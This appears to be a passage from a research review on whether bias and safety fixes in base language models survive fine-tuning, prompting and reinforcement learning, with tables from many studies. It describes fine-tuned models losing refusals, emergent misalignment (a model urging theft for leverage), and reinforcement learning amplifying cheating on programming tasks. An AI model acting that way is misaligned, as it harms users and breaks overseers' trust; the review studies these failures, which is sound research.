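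The experiments covered six datasets and three kinds of bias. The table shows what happened when the new data came from a different source or task. The template gap uses artificial sentences that each contain a group name. For each name, it takes the difference between the false positive rate for sentences with that name and the overall rate, ignoring sign, and adds up these differences. News false alarms are the share of harmless *New York Times* sentences mentioning a group that the classifier called hateful. In the last row, the system has to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and the gap is how much less accurate it is when the answer contradicts a stereotype. Lower numbers are better throughout.

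| New task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Earlier task, no bias reduction | Earlier task with bias reduction | Bias reduction in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, template gap | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech on Gab, news false alarms | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, template gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, news false alarms | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% | 16.3% |
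| Toxicity on Twitter, false alarms on African American English | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Pronoun resolution, stereotype gap | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

The fix cut the template gap by about 40 per cent on both hate-speech datasets compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but much of that reduction came from training on another hate-speech dataset first. On Gab, the extra training alone lowered the gap from 20.0 to 14.0. The fix lowered it to 12.2, and that further drop of 1.8 is well within the variation between runs. On Stormfront, the fix made a clearer difference to false alarms on news, and on Twitter it worked better than reducing bias directly in the new task.

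The fix also carried over better when both stages used the same task and data. When each stage used half of the Gab data, the template gap was 10.0 with the fix and 17.7 without it. When the task changed from predicting occupations to resolving pronouns, the model ended up more biased than if it had skipped the first task. Fixes for several biases at once were unreliable. One combination reduced both group-name and dialect bias, another failed on group names, and a version covering three biases usually produced a model that was useless at resolving pronouns.

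Freezing the repaired weights raised the false alarm rate on African American English from 18.8 to 35.2 per cent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task properly and so relies on crude cues. When they left the weights free to change, the fix lasted because group names started with little influence on the prediction and the gradient of that influence was also small, so training did little to increase it.

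### Removing stereotypes from RoBERTa itself

Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model directly, then fine-tuned it for two tasks that other researchers had already found to produce biased classifiers.

One task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. The researchers removed the pronouns from the text beforehand but kept a record of them, so that they could compare how often the classifier recognised each group. For occupation y the measure is

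TPB_y = TPR_y,she / TPR_y,he,

where TPR is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. If it recognised 60 per cent of the surgeons whose biographies used "she" and 78 per cent of those whose biographies used "he", the ratio would be 0.77. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

The other task was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 posts from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Jewish", the measure of bias was how much more often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned the term than harmless comments in general.

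Before fine-tuning, they altered RoBERTa in one of three ways: adding random noise to its word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), replacing all its weights with random ones, or applying SentDebias, which subtracts directions associated with gender. They ran SentDebias at up to 50 times its standard strength, and also in reverse to add bias. For each change, the table gives the correlation between the pattern of bias across occupations or identity terms with the change and the pattern without it. A correlation of 1 means the patterns are the same.

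| Change before fine-tuning | Biographies: base model | Biographies: classifier | Comments: base model | Comments: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias at 50 times strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

Changes in the base model's bias did not match changes in the fine-tuned classifier's, and random weights showed this most clearly. A network with no pretraining learned nearly the same occupational biases as RoBERTa, so training on the biographies alone was enough to produce them. It was also a less accurate classifier, at 80.4 per cent against RoBERTa's 86.3. Uniform noise had the opposite effect on the biography task, leaving the base model's pattern of bias almost intact but disturbing the classifier's the most.

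The correlation of 0.96 for SentDebias doesn't show whether the gaps shrank, because a correlation doesn't depend on their size. If the method had halved every gap, the correlation would have been 1. The base model's own pattern had a correlation of 0.87 after SentDebias, even though its stereotypes had become much weaker. The sizes of the gaps are better evidence, and they barely changed. At every strength, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she".

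On the Wikipedia task, noise and random weights slightly reduced the typical bias. But the largest biases, including the one against comments containing "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

### The case against the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues found that the base model's bias correlated with the classifier's bias, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. They attribute this to bias that the two sets of training data share. For example, men outnumber women among surgeons in both the pretraining text and the biographies, so a model can learn the same association from either.

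To test this, they fitted the regression

log TPB = β₀ + β₁ · PRB + β₂ · π + controls.

PRB is the pronoun-ranking score of the base model, and π is the share of biographies in that occupation that use "she". The controls account for differences between test sentences and between altered versions of the model. If the hypothesis held, β₁ would be positive and matter more than β₂.

For biographies, the fine-tuning data mattered much more than the base model's bias. Raising the share of "she" biographies by ten percentage points was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio. Weakening the base model's stereotype about nurses by as much as SentDebias did was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent, in the wrong direction. In the unaltered model, the base model's bias alone explained 3 per cent of the variation, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised that to 50 per cent.

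The Wikipedia result is less one-sided than Steed and colleagues' summary suggests. The share of a term's mentions in the fine-tuning data that were toxic explained more than the base model's bias did, but adding that share to the regression left the coefficient for the base model's bias unchanged at 0.57. The toxic share therefore does not explain the link between the base model and the classifier in that result.

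Steed and colleagues tested whether correcting the fine-tuning data reduces bias. They equalised the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, and the classifier's biases stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Equal numbers do not change how people write about female and male surgeons, so the classifier could still learn bias from those differences.

They also deleted every Wikipedia comment that mentioned an identity term, for both the pretrained model and one with random weights. With the earlier results, this gives four cases. Each entry is the correlation with the ordinary classifier's bias.

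| Starting model | All comments kept | Comments with identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 1 (by definition) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when both of its sources, the base model and the fine-tuning data, had been cleaned. RoBERTa had already learned from web text that "gay" is often an insult, and it classed a text containing only that word as toxic. A randomly initialised network learned the same association from the fine-tuning comments, and even a few mentions were enough. A developer who cleans only the base model or only the fine-tuning data may therefore see hardly any improvement and wrongly conclude that the part they cleaned did not matter.

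Better cleaning of the fine-tuning data can reduce bias. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the experiment with BERT. Rebalancing the biographies failed again. They then looked for words whose BERT embeddings were close to those of "he" and "she", checked the list by hand, and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This shrank the gap for every occupation. The gap almost vanished in a network with random weights, which again suggests that pretraining supplies part of the bias.

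### Why both results can be right

Jin and colleagues found that bias fixes carried over, while Steed and colleagues found almost no carry-over, but the two groups changed different things. Steed and colleagues used SentDebias, which alters how the model represents gender. Jin and colleagues trained the model not to rely on group names when deciding whether a post is hateful. In their clearest successes, the next task required the same kind of decision, so they had already fixed most of what the new classifier would use. When the task changed from occupations to pronouns, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared.

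The two studies also use different measures, so one model could show both a 40 per cent fall in the average gap and a correlation of 0.96 between patterns. Steed and colleagues regard the two results as compatible, because if fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, a fine-tuning stage designed to reduce bias can do so too.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, are more sceptical that bias fixes carry over. They further trained seven BERT-type models using three methods: removing gender directions, swapping gendered words in the text, and increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. All three lowered the models' intrinsic bias. After fine-tuning, the treated models were usually less biased than the untreated ones on a sentence-similarity task, but they tended to be more biased when predicting occupations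 and judging whether one sentence implies another.

The researchers measured bias in two of the models every 500 steps and found that it rose during fine-tuning on all three tasks, whether or not the model had been debiased. They attribute the rise to both the texts and the labels. A sentence can express a prejudice by itself, or a label can make a harmless pair of sentences prejudiced, as when the data states that "A nurse is walking" implies "A woman is walking".

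The similarity task had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 and 392,700 for the other two, and its text was the least dominated by male words. The fix may have lasted on that task because training was short or because the data was less skewed, but three tasks are too few to tell which. Kaneko and colleagues dismiss Jin and colleagues' result because they say it rests on one model and two gender datasets. The criticism about using one model is fair, but Jin and colleagues used six datasets, four of which had nothing to do with gender.

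### Whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones

A developer who cannot foresee every application would like a score for the base model that predicts bias later on. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, looked for one in static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single vector whatever its context. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word w it calculates

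s(w) = (average cosine with male words) − (average cosine with female words),

then compares the average s for two sets of words, such as career and family, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If career words average 0.05, family words average −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the score is 1.6.

They trained hundreds of systems on word embeddings whose bias they had increased or reduced, for pronoun resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. The correlation between WEAT, a measure of bias in the embeddings, and the system's bias was fairly high in a few conditions, but in most it was absent or negative.

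*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) points out that WEAT and the application tests sometimes measured different stereotypes. One of the word lists linked boys to mathematics and girls to the arts, while the pronoun test used doctors and secretaries. An embedding could have one of these stereotypes without the other. When Katô and Miyao repeated the analysis with words from each application's own test data, correlations were moderate to high for some applications but still weak or absent for others. Mismatched stereotypes therefore explain only part of the earlier failure.

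In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found a similar dependence on data in RoBERTa occupation classifiers. Their intrinsic measure was how easily a probe could extract gender from the activations. It accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in one form of extrinsic bias when measured on the biographies the classifiers used, but 2.5 per cent when measured on sentences from a different gender-bias test.

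This is bad news for anyone who wants to certify a base model, because the informative version of the test needs the application's own data, which a base-model developer does not have. Orgad and Belinkov also probed the classifiers only after fine-tuning, so even the high figure relates a finished application's internal representations to its behaviour. It does not show that a score taken before fine-tuning would have predicted that behaviour.

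Kaneko and colleagues compared three intrinsic and three extrinsic bias measures across 28 BERT-type models, made up of seven originals and their debiased versions. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Of the nine pairs of intrinsic and extrinsic measures, only two had a statistically significant correlation before fine-tuning, and one did afterwards. They advise against using an intrinsic score alone to decide whether a model is fit for use.

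Extrinsic measures can mislead too. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original biographies and on a set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the gender gap in precision (the share of predictions for an occupation that are correct) and the proportion of women in the training data was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the balanced one. The gap in true positive rates, which Steed and colleagues used, hardly changed, so their main finding on biographies does not seem to depend on whether the test set is balanced.

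### Prompted and instruction-tuned models

People often adapt current models with a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple studied this kind of adaptation in versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral that predict text from left to right.

They used 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two workers, such as a doctor and a nurse. For each of 40 occupations, bias is the rate at which the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male minus the rate when it is female. Without a prompt, they took the model's pick to be the occupation it gave the higher probability as a continuation. With a prompt, they asked a multiple-choice question, either alone or after three solved examples.

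Most of the experiments started from instruction-tuned models, but some started from the base versions of Mistral and Falcon. The table shows average bias regardless of whether an occupation leans male or female, and the correlation is across occupations.

| Model and setting | Average bias | Correlation with the unprompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, unprompted | 40.9 | |
| … with a question | 29.1 | 0.98 |
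| … with a question and examples | 23.5 | 0.96 |
| … after instruction tuning, unprompted | 34.1 | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B base, unprompted | 30.9 | |
| … with a question | 23.8 | 0.96 |
| … with a question and examples | 26.2 | 0.97 |
| … after instruction tuning, unprompted | 29.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B instruction-tuned, unprompted | 22.0 | |
| … with a question | 9.9 | 0.94 |

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that bias transfers in these models and that developers should make the pretrained model fairer. Occupations generally kept the same gender leanings after instruction tuning or prompting. For example, a model that linked carpenters with men beforehand generally still did so afterwards.

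Results for other groups are weaker than they look. On a question-answering test, the correlation for age was at least 0.98, but the calculation used only two groups, old and not old, with five runs each. A correlation near 1 between two groups shows little more than that the same group scored higher on both measurements. The correlation was as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

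### What a correlation across occupations leaves out

A high correlation does not show that reducing the base model's bias would reduce the application's. Suppose a base model has biases of 60, 20 and −40 for three occupations, and the prompted model has biases of 30, 10 and −20. The correlation is exactly 1, although prompting has halved every bias. If a developer then halves the base model's biases and the prompted model's biases do not change, the correlation is still 1, but users see as much bias as before.

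The average bias of the Llama model in the table fell by over half when the researchers asked a question, but the correlation stayed at 0.94. An earlier paper by the same team, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), tested the effect of adding an instruction to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. Llama 3 8B's average bias was 25.8 with the equality instruction, 27.8 with neither and 32.8 with the misogyny instruction. The correlation with the unprompted model was at least 0.96 each time.

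A prompt can even reverse the pattern. When Sivakumar and colleagues told the same model that all members of one occupation were men and all members of the other were women, contrary to the usual stereotype, the correlation fell to −0.62. Average bias was still 18.1, because the model had partly replaced old stereotypes with new ones. In Falcon, the same kind of prompt left the correlation at 0.87.

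These results seem to conflict with the older studies partly because the researchers compared different things. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, which shows whether the same people are likely to be harmed after adaptation. Kaneko and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared many models, which comes closer to showing whether a less biased base model gives a less biased application. One correlation can be high while the other is near zero. Lum and colleagues also compared models, and found that simple bias tests did not help choose among seven instruction-tuned models.

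There is still good reason to expect upstream fixes to matter more for prompting than for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach a repaired model its old biases again, as it taught them to a network with random weights. A prompt contains far less text to learn from, so most of a prompted model's stereotypes must come from its weights. A fix that removed those stereotypes from the weights should therefore help. But a fix might only change the model's answers in the format the developer tested. Sivakumar and colleagues did not repair any model before prompting it, and they say they make no causal claim.

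### Which models and methods the evidence covers

| Source | Models | Change before adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | RoBERTa | Bias reduction in an earlier fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa | SentDebias, noise, random weights | Fine-tuning |
| Baksi and colleagues | BERT | Noise, random weights | Fine-tuning |
| Kaneko and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Further training by three debiasing methods | Fine-tuning |
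| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues; Katô and Miyao | Static word embeddings | Bias made weaker or stronger | Training a new system on the embeddings |
| Orgad and Belinkov | RoBERTa | None; they varied the fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning |
| Mackraz and colleagues | Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral | None | Prompting |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral | None | Prompting, instruction tuning |

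The evidence that upstream fixes fail comes from static embeddings and from small models that read text in both directions (Steed and colleagues' had about 125 million parameters). Nearly all of it concerns classifiers or pronoun resolvers. The evidence that bias persists in generative models comes from experiments in which nobody tried to remove it first.

None of these studies reduced bias in a left-to-right base model and then measured it after fine-tuning or prompting. They also did not test whether a bias fix survives preference training, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. None tested whether removing toxic sentences from the pretraining data, as Trhlik and colleagues did, makes applications fairer. None combined a debiased base model with carefully cleaned fine-tuning data, although the experiments with random weights suggest that this combination is most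 likely to work.

The missing experiment is fairly simple to design. A researcher would debias one of two copies of a base model, fine-tune and prompt both copies in the same way, and compare the size of the gaps between groups in the finished applications. Running the experiment once with ordinary fine-tuning data and once with clean data would show whether debiasing the base model and cleaning the data each depend on the other to work.

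## How later training preserves or undoes a fix

Researchers have proposed two accounts of what later training does to a network and whether a fix survives it. The two accounts lead to different advice about when to make a fix.

### A thin layer, or a pull back to pretraining

On the first account, fine-tuning leaves most of a model's abilities in place and mainly changes when the model uses them. This would explain why brief retraining undoes safeguards that only hide knowledge. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several findings that fit this account. In one, preference training taught a model to bypass toxic directions in its activations without removing them. In another, by Jain and colleagues, safety fine-tuning made small changes that sent unsafe requests along a different path through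 the network.

Later training can add more than a thin layer to a model. Enough training on biology papers teaches a filtered model facts it never learned before, so the thin-layer account describes short fine-tuning better than long retraining.

The second account is elasticity, a term from Ji and colleagues (2025). As Tice and colleagues summarise it, models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining, and this effect seems to grow with model size and the amount of pretraining data. But the amount of text can't be all that matters, since a small set of documents about aligned AIs changed Tice and colleagues' own base model most when it came last in training.

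In their simplest forms, the two accounts make these predictions:

| Account | Fix made during pretraining | Fix made to the finished base model |
|---|---|---|
| Thin layer | Lasts, because there is no hidden ability to uncover | Lasts through unrelated training, but a little training that calls for the ability restores it |
| Elasticity | Lasts, because the behaviour the model reverts to already includes the fix | Fades even under unrelated training, and more so in larger models |

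Both accounts fit the biology filter result, in which the filter's effect survived training on unrelated text. Circuit breaking, an edit to the finished model, stopped working after the same kind of training, which favours elasticity. But the thin-layer account could also explain this if unrelated training damages any shallow, recent change, without pulling the model towards pretraining in particular. To decide between the accounts, one would have to show that the model returns specifically to its old behaviour, not just that the fix wears off.

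### What harmless fine-tuning changes

Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. Most versions used low-rank adapters and only 1,600 training examples. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, began to plan the robbery, but one given the same amount of training on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics, still refused.

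Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in all 21 low-rank fine-tunes of the seven main models, whereas fine-tuning on GSM8K did so in only one of those models. Maini and colleagues used GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, to test whether the effects of safety pretraining described earlier persist, so those effects may not survive fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset.

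To find out whether the models had stopped recognising harm or had only stopped refusing, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at two points, the last token of the request and the last token before the reply. At each point they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

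d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups.

Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before it, where d′ is the gap between the two means divided by the spread. At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the reply, median retention was 0.87 in models that still refused and 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened. In the models with weakened refusals, the gap had typically shrunk to 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. Together these changes give a retention of 0.41, close to the measured median.

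Models whose compliance rose more also lost more separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the reply (rank correlation −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. The models that ended up with weakened refusals had already lost about half of this separation after 25 of the 200 training steps.

These results fit the thin-layer account well, since the recognition of harm stayed while its link to refusal weakened. However, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly partly because the two kinds came from different collections. On requests from new sources, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the reply. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift before the reply causes the loss of refusal.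 They also started from chat models, so their results apply to a base model only by analogy. The analogy suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would probably leave a base model's ability to recognise harm mostly intact but could weaken any refusals it has learned.

Edits to the weights also lose some of their effect. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind harmful answers, then fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned chat models on Dolly, another set of harmless general instructions. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores from before this fine-tuning come from the English prompts in a separate test on the same benchmark.

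| Model | Unpruned, before Dolly | Pruned, before Dolly | Unpruned, after Dolly | Pruned, after Dolly | Reduction after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.088 | 0.011 | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Before fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly data, pruning had reduced harmfulness by 85 to 88 per cent in all three models. Llama kept all of that reduction after fine-tuning. In the larger Qwen model, fine-tuning raised the pruned model's harmfulness score by as much as it raised the unpruned model's, so most of the relative reduction disappeared. Elasticity predicts that larger models revert more, but a comparison of two Qwen sizes, with noticeable variation between runs, is weak evidence for this.

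### Equal refusals, different histories

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily harmful training changes them. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with three sizes of Qwen1.5. They trained one copy of each model on 1,000 safe replies. They trained another copy on harmful replies to the same prompts, and then on the same safe replies. Both copies then complied with fewer than 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test.

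Next they trained both copies on harmful replies and measured compliance as they went:

| Model size | Harmful examples | Safety training only | Harmful training, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 0.5 billion | 800 | 22.9% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 4 billion | 800 | 43.6% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 7 billion | 800 | 49.5% | 54.4% |

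The copy that had previously been harmful usually got worse faster. At 4 billion parameters, this difference had disappeared by 800 examples. At 7 billion, the difference after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between the three runs. The previously harmful copy had also had an extra round of training, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training rather than its content.

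Before this last stage, Yang and colleagues looked for traces of the harmful past. Their probe, DangerLens, lists the 20 vocabulary words that best match activations from the middle of the network. A language model that is not told which copy the words came from then counts those that name a harmful goal or a means to it. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter model refused a request while "phishing" was among the 20 words, and after training on 200 harmful examples it used the word in its answer.

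On average, copies with a harmful past had more such words, but the difference was small. It was largest at 4 billion parameters, at about one extra word in every nine or ten lists of 20. It disappeared in the smallest model, with a simpler way of translating activations. DangerLens is therefore more useful as evidence that some trace remains than for inspecting a single model whose history is unknown.

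For someone repairing a base model, the behavioural result matters more. A low harm score at release doesn't distinguish a model that never learned a harmful behaviour from one that learned it and then learned to suppress it, and the second may be easier to make harmful again. However, the model in this experiment learned the behaviour from only 1,000 fine-tuning examples, and harm learned throughout pretraining may leave more lasting traces.

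### Emergent misalignment

Later training can also bring out harm that nobody was trying to teach. In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious. Orgad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on bad medical advice. When told that the user had had enough of her husband, the model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage. The researchers counted a reply as emergent misalignment only if it was malicious, coherent and unrelated to the training subject. The last condition excludes harm the model was trained to produce, such as reckless investment tips from a model trained on them.

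The training examples could teach a model either to give bad medical advice or to be malicious in general. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict that models would become generally malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why they do.

They found that a model can learn the narrow lesson if training includes an extra penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions p is from another set q:

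KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

A penalty that is zero when the two sets match can discourage a model from changing more than the task requires. Without the penalty, training tends towards the general lesson, which fits the examples with a lower loss, is less affected by small disturbances, and has more influence on predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining. Models fine-tuned on different bad datasets learned the same direction for general misalignment.

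One possible explanation is that pretraining has already made "a malicious character" a useful concept for predicting text, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o supports this, because it was found with an autoencoder trained on the base model. So does Orgad and colleagues' further finding that deleting weights identified using one kind of bad advice often reduced emergent misalignment after training on another kind.

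If this reading is right, it makes sense to look for a remedy in the base model, but the remedy has to make the general lesson harder to learn, not just improve behaviour at the start. That may be why Tice and colleagues' aligned documents failed here. They greatly changed how the base model behaved when cast as an AI, but perhaps left malice just as easy to learn.

The size and permanence of the effect are less certain than its existence. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the replies in the training data. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Tests of a base-model fix against emergent misalignment should therefore use good and bad examples that match in length and style.

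### Harm that later training rewards

Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem, because it can make a behaviour common that the base model almost never showed. Many versions of it reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with β setting the strength of the penalty. If one kind of answer earns a reward higher by r than the alternative, the ideal result of this training is

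new odds = old odds × exp(r/β).

Suppose cheating on a programming task earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of cheating by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A base model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts would cheat 96 per cent of the time after training, although a tester who sampled 100 answers from the base model would most likely have seen no cheating. A fix that made cheating ten times rarer in the base model would lower the final rate only to 69 per cent. Real training stops short of this ideal, and it can reward cheating only if the model happens to cheat during training. But a language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, so almost no fix to the base model rules the behaviour out.

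In the quarantine-token experiments, reinforcement learning may have created the unprotected model's bad behaviour or only strengthened a slight tendency the base model already had. Either way, a clean test of the base model would not have guaranteed that it would behave well after this training.

Repeated training does not always amplify a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as misalignment or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous models' outputs. They scored each trait out of 100 and counted a rise of at least 15 points, after four or more rounds, as amplification. When base models were trained on documents written by their predecessors, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials, and small changes in the amount of data could make it disappear.

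In preference training, by contrast, traits such as superstitious optimism grew reliably when each round continued from the previous round's weights and used that model's own answers as the preferred ones, but mostly did not grow when each round started again from the original model. A developer who keeps updating one model on its users' preferences could therefore strengthen a tendency that was weak after the first round of post-training.

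### A test of carry-over

No experiment described so far combines everything needed to tell whether a base-model fix lasts. A good one would extend the two-copy comparison proposed for bias fixes:

1. Prepare a treated and an untreated base model that differ only in the fix. Where the fix removes or adds text, add a third base that has an equal amount of unrelated text removed or added.
2. Give all the bases identical later training, with the same data, order and settings.
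3. Make several kinds of derivative, including a classifier, an assistant trained on general instructions, a model trained on one narrow task, and models that have had preference training and reinforcement learning. Use both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning.
4. Repeat each step with several random seeds. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, changing only the seed moved harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points.
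5. Measure harm and general ability at every stage, with the same prompts throughout. A derivative that does less harm only because it can do less of anything is not a success.
6. Train the finished derivatives on a small amount of harmful text, since equal scores can conceal unequal resistance.

The first step costs the most. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about $35,000 in compute to train from scratch, so two bases with three seeds each would cost about $210,000. A fix made in midtraining is much cheaper to test because every copy can start from the same pretrained checkpoint. However, the repeats then don't capture variation from pretraining.

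One number can summarise how much of the fix is left:

carry-over ratio = (untreated derivative − treated derivative) / (untreated base − treated base),

where each term is a rate of harm. A ratio of 1 means the whole difference survived, and 0 means none of it did. A negative ratio means the fix now does the opposite of what it did in the base.

Tice and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation, provided the prompts match. Their best-known results do not. The base models' prompt said only that the reader was an AI, while the 9 per cent they highlight after post-training comes from a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The closest match is a post-training test whose system prompt was "You are an AI assistant." For aligned documents throughout training, it gives

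(41.0 − 12.4) / (44.7 − 9.2) = 28.6 / 35.5 = 0.81.

The same calculation works for their other models. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the treated model was worse.

| Change to the text about AI | Gap in base, article questions | Gap after post-training, article questions | Ratio, article questions | Ratio, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 13.8 | 9.6 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
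| Aligned documents throughout | 35.5 | 28.6 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 38.7 | 20.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 43.8 | 26.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | −6.1 | 14.2 | −2.3 | −39 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | −22.5 | −5.8 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | −28.8 | −6.5 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Aligned documents kept more of their effect through post-training when they were present from the start, as elasticity predicts. Elasticity does not predict, however, that documents added last would keep slightly more of their effect than those added in midtraining. Late misaligned documents lost far more of their effect than late aligned ones, perhaps because the post-training included safety examples that counteracted them.

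These ratios are approximate. Variation between prompt formats alone gives the 0.81 an error of roughly 0.08, and one training run per model is too few to estimate the error from random seeds. The choice of system prompt matters more. The figure would be 0.68 with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt and 0.61 with no system prompt.

The two large negative ratios come from dividing by a small gap in the base model. On the textbook questions, including misaligned documents throughout training had changed the base model's result by only half a percentage point, so the ratio has no useful meaning.

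The ratio can also mislead when later training makes every model more harmful. If we take Orgad and colleagues' chat models as the starting point, Llama's ratio after Dolly is 0.264 / 0.022 = 12, mainly because the unpruned model became much more harmful. The largest Qwen model has a seemingly good ratio of 0.87, even though the pruned model's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.153. A developer should therefore publish all four rates along with the ratio and judge the derivative by how much harm it still does.
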